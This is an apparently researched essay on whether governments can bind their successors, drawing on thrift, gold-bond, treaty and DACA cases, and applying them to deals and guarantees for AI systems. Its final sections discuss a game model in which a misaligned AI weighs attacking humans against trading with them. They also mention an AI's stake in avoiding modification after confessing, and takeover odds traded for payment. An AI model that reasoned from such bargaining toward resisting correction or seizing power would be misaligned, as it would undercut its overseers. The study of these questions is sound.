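The AI cases are too few and too recent to show how long statutes last. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) provides better evidence. It tracked federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and recorded whether a later Congress ended them, restructured them or changed their funding. Terminations and restructurings were common, and budgets also changed significantly, although many political scientists had assumed that such programmes were almost impossible to end.

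Berry and colleagues argue that this happens because a programme starts with a majority behind it, but elections gradually replace that majority's members. They therefore expected a programme to be most at risk when the parties' strength in Congress differed substantially from what it had been at enactment, and their results supported this. Lewis's research on agencies also found more terminations after political turnover. For a payment promised to an AI system and due in ten years, the relevant risk is the combined effect of five congressional elections.

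The finding undermines the assumption that a commitment will last once a legislature has passed it, but the study does not show that statutes are as easy to reverse as executive orders. It has no comparison group of programmes created by order, and ending a statutory programme still takes a law or a decision to stop funding it. The study's categories are also broad, and a programme counted as restructured may be one that Congress changed to improve it.

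A statutory commitment can also fail without being repealed. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, survived every attempt to repeal it. But according to *After Defeat*, a historical study of the opposition to the law, opponents overturned one major provision, narrowed the law's reach and complicated its implementation. The provision was the penalty for going without insurance, which Congress cut to zero in 2017 while leaving the requirement itself in the statute.

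A president can get a similar result by not enforcing a law. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department to hold off for 75 days on enforcing a 2024 statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Congress had passed that law with large majorities, and the Supreme Court had upheld it three days earlier. Trump extended the delay several times during 2025.

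The executive can also weaken a statutory body through its funding. A 1998 statute recognised USAID as a separate agency, but the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 without Congress first repealing that law. An AI testing body with a statute and a $10 million budget would be much easier to weaken. Its staff could find well-paid jobs elsewhere, so a few months of uncertain funding might be enough to lose the people who know how to run the tests.

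## How far law lets a government bind its successors

British and American courts rarely stop a new government from abandoning its predecessor's policy. They sometimes order it to pay compensation for breaking a contract, or require officials to consider people who relied on a promise before they withdraw it. American savings banks won compensation after Congress broke a bargain with them in 1989, but the last payment was not made until 2015. Holders of gold bonds, three Native nations and a Swedish shipping company also had specific promises from a government, but they all lost in court.

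### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

In Britain, a parliament cannot bind later ones because of parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that Parliament can make or repeal any law. The jurist William Blackstone explained in 1765 that a parliament able to bind its successors would have to be superior to them, and that the sovereign power has no superior. An ordinary majority can therefore undo even a law designed to resist change. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required the votes of two thirds of MPs to call an early election. When Boris Johnson could not get two thirds in 2019, Parliament called the election through a short act passed by simple majority.

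American courts start from the same rule, but the Constitution binds every legislature. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of them bribed, sold a huge area of western land to private companies. Voters replaced them, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature may repeal its predecessor's general laws. But he held that Georgia could not take back land it had already granted, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts.

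That clause does not apply to the federal government, as Justice David Souter noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Congress can still create rights that bind later Congresses, but Souter called the extent of this power "somewhat obscure". The courts narrowed Marshall's rule for the states. Mississippi sold a company a charter to run lotteries and then outlawed them. In 1880 the Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health, safety and morals.

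The main reason for the rule is democratic. If a legislature could make its laws permanent, a party expecting to lose an election could lock in its programme, and the voters who rejected the party could not change that programme. Thomas Jefferson took this further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that laws and public debts should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, so it is fair for those generations to help repay them.

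Madison's reply shows the rule's drawback. A government that cannot bind its successors will struggle to borrow for 30 years, or to persuade a company to accept a liability today in return for favourable treatment later. Courts have looked for a compromise in which the new legislature can change the law but must compensate people who hold a contract.

### The bargain with the savings banks

The leading American case on this compromise arose from the collapse of the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money as mortgages. Many held long-term, low-rate fixed mortgages when interest rates jumped around 1980, so they were paying depositors more than they earned from borrowers. About 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal government insured the deposits through the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). By 1985 FSLIC had $4.55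 billion in reserves, but regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

Regulators could not afford to close the failing thrifts, so they asked healthy ones and outside investors to take them over. The failing thrifts owed more than their assets were worth, so buyers needed an incentive, and regulators mostly offered favourable accounting. A buyer could record the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it towards the capital that every thrift had to hold against losses, and write it off over as long as 40 years.

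Glendale Federal, a healthy California thrift, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981. It took over a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded the fair value of its assets by $734 million. Without the special accounting, the merged bank would have been insolvent from its first day, with a net worth of −$457 million. Counting the shortfall as goodwill allowed it to meet the capital rules. The government avoided an immediate bill but still insured the deposits.

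Counting this goodwill as capital was poor regulation, because it could not repay depositors. In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required thrifts to hold core capital worth at least 3 per cent of their assets and phased out supervisory goodwill as part of that capital by 1995. More than 500 thrifts reported that they failed at least one of the new capital tests. Regulators seized and liquidated the thrifts owned by two buyers, Winstar and Statesman. Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private money. All three sued the United States for breach of contract.

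### The government's defences

The government argued first that it had promised nothing and had only described the accounting rules then in force. The courts found this implausible because, without a promise, Glendale would have been staking its existence on rules that regulators often changed. The wording of such a contract still matters. In a separate case, an appeals court found that a thrift's agreement expressly let the government change the capital requirements without any responsibility to the thrift.

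Government lawyers then relied on the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts presume that a government has kept its sovereign powers, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless a contract gives them up in unmistakable terms. None of the thrifts' contracts contained a promise that Congress would not change the capital rules.

Souter, writing for four of the nine justices, answered that the contracts insured the thrifts against a change in the rules and left Congress free to regulate. He borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier justice, in which someone who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow cannot control the weather but can agree to pay if the day stays dry. Under Souter's test, the doctrine applies only if enforcing the contract would block the use of a sovereign power. Refunding a tax to a company that had been promised an exemption would do that,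 because the refund would cancel the tax. A thrift that received compensation would still have to meet the new capital rules, so the doctrine would not apply.

The other main defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, which excuses the government when a "public and general" act prevents it from performing a contract. In a case decided in 1925, a merchant named Horowitz had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department. Another federal agency banned rail shipments of silk, and the price fell before the goods arrived. The Supreme Court refused him damages because a private seller would not have been liable for a delay caused by the same ban.

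Souter and two other justices held that the 1989 act was not general enough to qualify for the defence, because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had said so in debate, and some complained that the government was reneging. A fourth justice, Sandra Day O'Connor, accepted Souter's alternative argument that the defence would fail even if the act were general. A party can escape a contract when an event that nobody planned for makes performance impossible, but here both sides had foreseen that the rules might change, and the contract existed to deal with that possibility.

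The government also argued that its officials had no authority to make such promises. This argument failed because a 1978 law allowed FSLIC to guarantee buyers against losses from these mergers. Without a law like this one, an official's promise may not bind the government.

The thrifts won by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues agreed with the result but rejected Souter's account of the contracts as insurance, because almost every contract makes the promiser liable for failing to perform. They thought the unmistakability doctrine did apply and that the thrifts had satisfied it. Because no line of reasoning won five votes, the case gives less guidance than the seven-to-two result suggests. A careful contractor would now ask for a clause specifying who pays if the law changes.

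Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the government as contractor is not liable for what it does as lawmaker. His concern was serious, and Souter accepted that having to pay compensation could deter a legislature from replacing a harmful policy. But Souter replied that without compensation, the cost would fall on the firms that had trusted the government, and future contractors would charge more. Souter's answer is better for these contracts, because Congress remained free to fix a bad policy and taxpayers had benefited from postponing the expense.

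### What the thrifts recovered

The 1996 ruling settled only that the government was liable, so each thrift then had to prove its losses. A 2001 report for Congress, Murphy's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*, put the total claims in about 120 cases at $20 billion to $30 billion. Five years after the ruling, only 15 cases had ended, nine in dismissal and six in settlement.

Contract law offers three main measures of damages, and Glendale sought all three. Expectation damages would give Glendale the profits it would have made if the government had kept its promise. Restitution would return the benefit the government had gained from the deal. Reliance damages would cover the losses Glendale had suffered because it trusted the promise.

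A trial court awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, mostly as restitution. The appeals court threw out the restitution in 2001. It reasoned that the government had not clearly avoided the cost of the Florida thrift's whole deficit, because interest rates later fell and nobody ever had to pay most of it. The government had instead gained time, and Glendale had not proved what that time was worth. The claim for lost profits also failed as too speculative, after Glendale's officials gave conflicting sworn accounts of what they would have done with more capital.

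That left reliance damages of $381 million, mainly for the higher interest that Glendale had to pay once it fell below the capital requirements. The appeals court upheld this sum in 2004, 15 years after the breach. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, government lawyers Clement, Schiffer and colleagues still argued that the award was unjustified, since Glendale had eventually sold the Florida business at a profit. About 45 of the cases were still open at that point.

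The last active case belonged to Anchor Savings Bank, which had sold its East Coast branches and a profitable mortgage company to meet the new rules. Jones Day (2009), the law firm that represented it, says Anchor won on liability in 2002 and, after a 2005 trial on damages, received a decision in its favour in 2008. Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015) gives a later total of $419.6 million. JPMorgan Chase owned the bank by December 2015, when the government paid $513.6 million, including an allowance for tax. The payment came more than 26 years after Congress changed the law.

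By the end of 2015, the Treasury had provided $2.3 billion to the fund responsible for these claims to pay them, according to the accounts of the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. That is between 8 and 12 per cent of the amount claimed, although the fund may have paid some early settlements from its own money. Claimants tend to ask for more than they lost, so the courts did not necessarily undercompensate them by that much. But several thrifts that proved a breach recovered nothing because they could not prove a loss.

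No court let a thrift count its goodwill as capital again or gave Winstar and Statesman back their banks. A contract with a government can therefore entitle the other party to damages without making the government keep its promise. Damages are enough for a company that mainly wants a return on its money and can wait, but they are much less useful to someone who needs what was promised or whose loss is hard to state in dollars.

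### Gold bonds, a treaty and a detained ship

John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from the First World War that promised payment in gold coin "of the present standard of value". In June 1933 Congress cancelled such clauses in public and private contracts, and in January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.24. Perry asked for about $16,930 in paper dollars, the bond's face value adjusted for the cut (10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15.24).

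In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes read the gold clause as an assurance that bondholders would not lose money if the currency lost value, and held that Congress had no power to cancel it in the government's own bonds. But he awarded Perry nothing. Americans could no longer freely hold or export gold coin, so Perry could not have sold the coins at the world price, and he had not shown that $10,000 bought less in American shops than before. Hughes concluded that paying him the extra would be an "unjustified enrichment".

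The reasoning is partly circular, since Perry had no lawful market for gold only because the government that owed him the gold had closed it. Four justices dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gold Clause Cases*, accusing the majority of allowing the "repudiation of national obligations". Still, there was a practical case for the result, because paying every holder of a gold bond 69 per cent more than its face value would have been very expensive in the middle of the Depression, when prices had fallen sharply. A later bondholder might have proved a loss, but in August 1935 Congress withdrew permission to sue over the gold clauses, leaving only a few months for new claims.

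In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache nations that no later treaty giving up part of their shared reservation would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners obtained an agreement to sell about two million acres for $2 million, according to *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. The nations said almost at once that the commissioners had defrauded them, and disputed that enough men had signed. Congress approved an amended version in 1900 and opened the land to settlers.

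Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the secretary of the interior, arguing that the government had broken the treaty and taken property without the fair compensation the Constitution requires. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the three-quarters clause could not materially limit Congress's authority over Native peoples' affairs. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)* describes the decision as unanimous. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to investigate the fraud allegations.

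The ruling still stands, but according to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, later decisions have recognised constitutional limits on Congress, especially concerning property. The best-known decision concerns the Black Hills of South Dakota, which Congress took from the Sioux in 1877 despite a treaty with a similar three-quarters clause. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus more than a century's interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. As in the thrifts' cases, they could win compensation for the broken promise but could not make the government keep it.

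The British case began during the First World War, when neutral ships that entered British ports risked detention. A Swedish company obtained an assurance from British officials that its steamship *Amphitrite* could leave if it brought an approved cargo. The ship made one voyage safely, but the authorities refused to let it leave after the next. The company sued for breach of contract, as the constitutional law blog I-CONnect recounts. Mr Justice Rowlatt ruled in 1921 that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract but could not "fetter its future executive action".

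The *Amphitrite* ruling went further than it needed to. The company wanted money, and paying it would not have stopped the government from detaining a ship in wartime. On Souter's reasoning, the judge could have treated the assurance as a promise to pay if the ship was detained. Lawyers have continued to rely on the rule, however. vLex's *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* lists a 2005 case in which a claimant cited it.

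### When reliance counted

British courts have since given some protection to people who relied on a promise but had no contract. Pamela Coughlan was severely disabled in a road accident in 1971. In 1993 the local health authority persuaded her and a few other patients to move from a hospital to Mardon House, a purpose-built home in Exeter, by promising they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close the home because it had become too expensive.

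The Court of Appeal stopped the closure in 1999, so Coughlan had the promise itself kept, which the thrifts had not. The court held that an official promise can create a "legitimate expectation" of the promised thing itself, and that breaking the promise may be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power. The judges weighed the unfairness against the authority's reasons for breaking the promise. The promise was clear and important to the few people who received it, and the authority would lose only money by keeping it. The authority had also not offered an equally suitable home.

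The Chagos Islanders, whom Britain had removed from their homes in the Indian Ocean to make way for an American military base, had much less success with the same doctrine. In November 2000 the foreign secretary, Robin Cook, announced that he would change the law to let them return to the outer islands. The same government reversed this in 2004, citing cost and defence. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal by three votes to two. The majority found no clear promise of permanent resettlement and thought the government's reasons were strong enough in any case. Courts are much more willing to enforce a promise to a few people in a care home than one that affects defence and foreign relations.

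Heavy spending in reliance on a policy does not by itself create a right. In the 1970s the entrepreneur Freddie Laker planned Skytrain, a cheap transatlantic air service. According to the judgment published by BAILII, an archive of court decisions, he had bought three jumbo jets and spent £6 million to £7 million when the British government blocked the service in 1975. Laker won in the Court of Appeal the next year, chiefly because the minister's new policy conflicted with the aims Parliament had written into the airline licensing law, and less because of what he had spent.

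American federal courts have no equivalent of the Coughlan doctrine, but they can require an agency to consider reliance. In 2012 the Obama administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let people brought to the country illegally as children live and work there for renewable two-year periods. About 700,000 people held this status when the Trump administration moved to end the programme in September 2017. Many had begun degrees, taken jobs or bought homes.

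In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the department's decision to end DACA. A statute requires agencies to give adequate reasons for their actions, and the department had not considered how people had relied on DACA or whether to keep part of it. The government pointed out that the programme was temporary and that its founding memorandum disclaimed any substantive right, much as executive orders do. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that these facts might weaken the case for protecting people's reliance on the programme, but that the department had to consider that reliance before deciding.

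Roberts added that the department could end DACA if it gave better reasons. The delay protected DACA's beneficiaries, because Trump left office seven months later without having ended the programme. The ruling would not have helped them against Congress or a president acting alone, since the statute that requires reasons applies to agencies. Other opponents could still challenge DACA, and in 2021 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the programme itself was unlawful.

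### Sovereign immunity and standing

A person with a good legal claim still needs a court that can hear it. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts without its consent. The United States consented generally to contract claims in the Tucker Act of 1887, which allowed the thrifts to sue. The act lets a claimant seek money, but generally not an order making the government perform the contract. Congress can also withdraw its consent, as it did for the gold bonds.

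In Britain, anyone suing the Crown over a contract once needed its permission, through a procedure called a petition of right. The Crown Proceedings Act of 1947 allowed ordinary lawsuits, but courts still cannot order the Crown to perform a contract. They can declare the claimant's rights, and ministers normally comply.

Payment is a separate obstacle because the US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised it. Charles Richmond asked federal staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed their outdated advice and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to restore them because no statute authorised the payment, and an official's mistaken advice could not substitute for a statute. Congress has provided a permanent fund for court judgments since 1956, so most successful claimants do not need Congress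 to vote on their payment.

A claimant must also have standing, which is the right to bring the case. American federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Disliking a change of policy is not enough. To sue over a broken contract, the claimant usually has to be a party to it or someone the parties meant to benefit. British courts require only a "sufficient interest" to challenge an official decision, but their rule for contracts is similar.

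The savings bank cases show how a breach can damage the victim's ability to sue. When regulators seized a savings bank, its legal claims could pass to the FDIC, a government body. Murphy describes a 1998 ruling in the Statesman case that let the FDIC pursue the bank's claim but let the private investors recover only what they had put in. In 2001 an appeals court dismissed an FDIC claim in another of the cases because any award would only have moved money from one part of the government to another. If only the investors had been able to sue, the bank's own losses would have gone uncompensated.

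### English public debt after 1688

Courts can make a government's promise credible, as can dividing power so that no single person can break it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued this about divided power in England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (*Journal of Economic History*, 1989).

Lenders to the Crown had little protection under the Stuart kings. The Crown forced wealthy subjects to lend, delayed repayment and dismissed judges who ruled against it. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million he owed London bankers. The bankers eventually sued and won in the House of Lords in 1700, but Parliament's settlement recognised only half of what they had lent.

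In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took control of taxation. A monarch acting alone could no longer change the terms of a loan. Parliament earmarked particular taxes for interest payments, and many of its members, or their friends, were lenders. Judges became harder to dismiss. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, managed much of the lending and could withhold new credit if the government defaulted on old loans. Parliament could still pass a law to default, but the Commons, the Lords and the Crown all had to agree.

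North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could borrow and at what interest rate. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The £140,000 a year needed to pay interest on £1 million at 14 per cent would cover more than £4.6 million at 3 per cent. The government gained from losing the power to default unilaterally, because lenders charged it less.

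The main objection is that the timing does not fit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in a 2006 study that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, and that wars explained much of their movement. If lenders had trusted the new constitution, rates should have fallen sooner. Rates were also falling elsewhere in Europe, so some of the later decline would probably have happened anyway.

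The political scientist David Stasavage offered a different explanation for the slow progress. He found that borrowing costs tended to be lower under the Whigs, who had close ties to the government's creditors, than under the Tories, many of whom were landowners paying the taxes that funded the debt. On this account, divided power protects a promise only while people who want it kept hold one of the vetoes, and a constitution cannot guarantee that because it depends on who wins elections.

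Both criticisms weaken the claim that 1688 made English debt credible at once, but not the more modest claim that a promise is harder to break when several institutions have to agree. Lenders seem to have fully trusted the new system only after seeing it survive wars and changes of party.

### Devices for binding successors

Besides contracts and statutes, a government can put money in trust, with a trustee who holds it for named beneficiaries. This works best if the money has left the government's control. The government still controls the Social Security trust funds, which finance American state pensions. Ephram Nestor paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for past membership of the Communist Party and stopped his pension under a law passed in 1954. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that he had no contractual or property right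 to the pension, because Congress had kept the power to change the programme. If an outside trustee held the money under a binding deed, a legislature would have to seize it instead of merely declining to pay it.

A constitutional right can stop a legislature from breaking the state's earlier promises. The Illinois constitution forbids the state to reduce its employees' pension benefits. In 2013 legislators cut the benefits anyway to deal with a severe funding shortfall, and in 2015 the state's highest court unanimously struck down the law. The drawback is that Illinois must pay the benefits even if its finances get worse, using money from taxpayers or other services.

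Giving a decision to an independent body, such as a central bank, takes it away from the politicians most tempted to break the promise. The body's independence depends on how strongly the law protects it. Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, but let the Treasury override it in extreme economic circumstances. The European Central Bank has firmer protection, because every EU member state must agree to change its founding treaty.

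These devices work better together. A contract backed by money in an outside trust, for example, gives the beneficiary a claim and a source of payment that needs no new vote.

| Device | What it protects | Remedy if the government breaks the promise | How a government can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The financial value of a promise to a named party | Usually damages, after the claimant proves a loss | Argue that officials lacked authority or that a general law excuses it; withdraw consent to sue; delay |
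| Money held in trust | A specific fund for named beneficiaries | A court order making the trustee pay | Keep control of the fund; seize, freeze or tax it; let inflation reduce its value |
| Statute | A policy or entitlement, until the legislature changes it | A court order making officials follow the law, if someone has standing | Repeal or amend it; cut its funding; decline to enforce it |
| Constitutional right | A right that ordinary legislation cannot remove | A judgment striking down the law, or compensation | Amend the constitution; persuade judges to read the right narrowly |
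| Independent body | Decisions that politicians might make for short-term reasons | The body's own decision, which courts may enforce | Replace its members; cut its budget; use override powers; change its founding law |

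## Government guarantees to AI systems compared with company promises

No government appears to have made a guarantee to an AI system by early December 2026. Researchers have designed several kinds of promises to AIs, but mostly for companies to make. Several American states have passed laws denying AIs legal personhood. A government guarantee could outlast a company's promise if it were backed by a statute and an outside trustee, but one that was only a policy could easily be less reliable than the company's promise.

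### Contract and property rights for AI systems

The proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the state the largest role. It would give capable AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Anyone could then make a promise to an AI, and ordinary courts would enforce it.

Their argument starts from a game between humans and a misaligned AI, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are invented: each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would get more if neither did.

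A law that only protected AIs, for example from deletion, might not change this. In this game, humans who exploit an obedient AI have 5,000 to share with it. The AI needs more than 1,000 of that to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can hold with 5,000 to share, but not with 3,999. Such protections also lack credibility because each one leaves humans worse off, so an AI has reason to expect humans to withdraw it.

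Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the model, each trade earns each side 3, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 available from an attack. Humans then have a selfish reason to keep the AI's rights in force.

This works only if trade is likely to continue. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight people give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the AI's rights are too likely to be cancelled, no number of trades would be enough. Suppose a government has a chance *p* of cancelling those rights before each new trade, after which the AI earns nothing. The AI's expected earnings are then 3/*p*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.0006. At 1,000 trades a year, this allows about a 45 per cent chance of cancellation each year.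 At one trade a year, even a 0.1 per cent chance would be too high.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is in a weak bargaining position, because it may have only one thing to sell. Cooperation in the model also depends on neither side knowing which trade will be the last. A promise to pay later for a confession has the same weakness as the protections that Salib and Goldstein consider unreliable, because humans only lose by paying once the payment is due.

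They accept that a later government might tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless. But they point out that few governments tax away the property of foreign companies, which usually cannot vote either, because doing so would destroy valuable trade. A foreign company, however, can leave or ask its own government for help, while an AI may be unable to move off the computers it runs on. Governments also sometimes act against their own economic interests. A footnote in the article describes how the Portuguese Inquisition took wealthy merchants' assets even though this stifled the country's trade.

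Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights early carries little risk, because humans would override them after a frightening incident. The prospect of an override may reassure voters, but it gives an AI less reason to rely on the rights. A cooperative AI could lose its property because of something another AI did.

### Promises made by AI companies

In most of the other proposals, a company makes the promise. In the Redwood Research plan, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, the developer donates money to a foundation, and the AI and the trustees decide together how to spend it. The AI then mainly has to trust the trustees instead of the company. The researchers would use the law to hold the trustees to their mission, but they expect this to be hard, so they would also choose trustees who care about the mission. They suggest that the United States may not be the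 best place to set up the foundation. A government would provide the courts but would not be a party to the deal.

Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) compares a legal contract enforced by a particular jurisdiction with a more complex scheme that adds several people's personal promises. These promises do not require a court to recognise the AI, but nobody can enforce them if the people who made them change their minds.

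An AI also has to know that an offer is real. Developers routinely test AIs in made-up situations, so an AI could reasonably suspect that an offer of payment was another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the analyst Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies stop staging fake deals and reserve a string of text for statements they guarantee to be true. He also proposes that they compensate AIs that suffered for helping them, and save the models' weights so that they can work out later what they owe. Finnveden relies on embarrassment to enforce these promises, since a company will find it awkward to break a public commitment. Compensation is also limited, because no company could give an AI 80 per cent of all future resources in return for giving up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world.

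Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for a hypothetical company. A compliance officer would review every use of the guaranteed-honest text and publish a report each quarter, and the company would protect employees who exposed violations. The draft is much weaker on payment, since the company "intends" to compensate AIs but says it "cannot make firm commitments at this stage". The draft also notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud.

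Payments that people can complete soon avoid some of these problems. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours payments that the AI can check and the company cannot take back, because an AI has good reason to fear that people will take anything it saves. They may not care about its interests, worry that their own property will be next, or expect to lose much future trade. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that small sums are easier to promise credibly, because an AI will know they cost humans little and a company can build a long record of paying them.

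A commenter on the taxonomy objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for humanity, and that any government worried about AI would strongly disapprove of private talks with a system known to be misaligned. The author replied that if governments took the risk seriously, they could organise the human side of the deal or take it on themselves.

| Proposal | Who makes the promise | Who enforces it | Role of government |
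|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and property rights | Anyone who contracts with an AI | Courts, at the AI's request | Creates the rights and could withdraw them |
| Foundation with trustees | The developer, then the foundation | Trustees, with courts as a possible backstop | Supplies the law that binds the trustees |
| Honesty and compensation policies | The developer | Public embarrassment and internal reviews | None |
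| Short, irreversible payments | The developer or another funder | Little need for enforcement after payment | Possible organiser or counterparty |

None of these proposals solves a problem that Peter Salib raised in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* An AI that confesses gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use, so it may lose the chance to cooperate later. A guarantee of money alone would not protect it from that.

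### State laws against AI personhood

American legislators are moving away from what Salib and Goldstein recommend. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or contain related provisions.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
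| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Both chambers passed a bill in April 2026; probably law |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Bill introduced in 2025 and sent to a House committee |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills introduced |

Sources disagree about whether Tennessee's bill is still pending. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the Senate passed it by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, and it went to the governor on 15 April. The forum post lists it as one of four that have passed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed it as pending in late June, which is probably wrong, because a Tennessee bill becomes law without a signature if the governor does not act in time. Most of the other legislatures on the article's list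 of pending bills had also ended their regular sessions, so those bills would have to start again.

Supporters of bans on AI personhood mainly want to keep people responsible for what their machines do. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsor wants to stop people from blaming an AI for their own conduct. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). The concern about responsibility is reasonable, because a company could otherwise try to shift liability to an AI with no money, but it applies much less to a fund that only holds a payment.

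The bills also try to settle scientific questions. Ohio's would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469*, but passing the bill would not determine whether they are sentient. The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it describes such laws as permanently closing the question of personhood, since a later legislature can repeal them.

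Whether a government can give an AI system a guarantee depends on the form the guarantee takes. Utah's law forbids public bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). A Utah agency therefore could not treat an AI as a party to a contract, though it could probably still sign one with a human trustee. A Missouri bill described in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* would also have stopped AIs from owning property, which would rule out paying one directly. Congress could override any such state law with a federal statute.

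Elsewhere, governments have made gestures towards recognising machines without promising them anything specific. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but did not explain what rights came with this. The same year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays for damage they cause, but the Commission did not propose one.

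### What companies have promised and delivered

Three company commitments give a rough comparison. In one, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, offered the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time and that the researchers kept the deal by donating the $4,000. The money changed Claude's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did.

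In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge is about a year old and costs little to keep, so nothing has seriously tested it. It also gives no assurance if Anthropic goes bankrupt, when a model would most need protection.

The third promise was much more expensive. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had the same chief executive on both dates.

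Three cases are too few to show how often companies keep their promises, but they fit the expectation that small, prompt payments are more reliable than large ones spread over years. OpenAI's reversal also shows that a company can break a promise as quickly as a government can, even without an election or a change of owner.

### Why state backing might last longer

The case for a state guarantee is that states outlive companies, can bind a company's new owners, and have courts that enforce promises.

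States tend to outlast companies, but this is weaker evidence for relying on government guarantees than it seems. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) found that about half of American listed companies disappear from the stock market within roughly ten years, often because another company buys them. A buyer usually takes over a company's debts, so the figure overstates the risk to a company's promises. The savings banks' case is better evidence for states, because the United States still existed and could pay more than 26 years after it broke its promise. A state's survival protects debts that its law still recognises when they fall due, but an AI would be relying on a particular commitment, which may be revoked much sooner. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months in a country that is about 250 years old.

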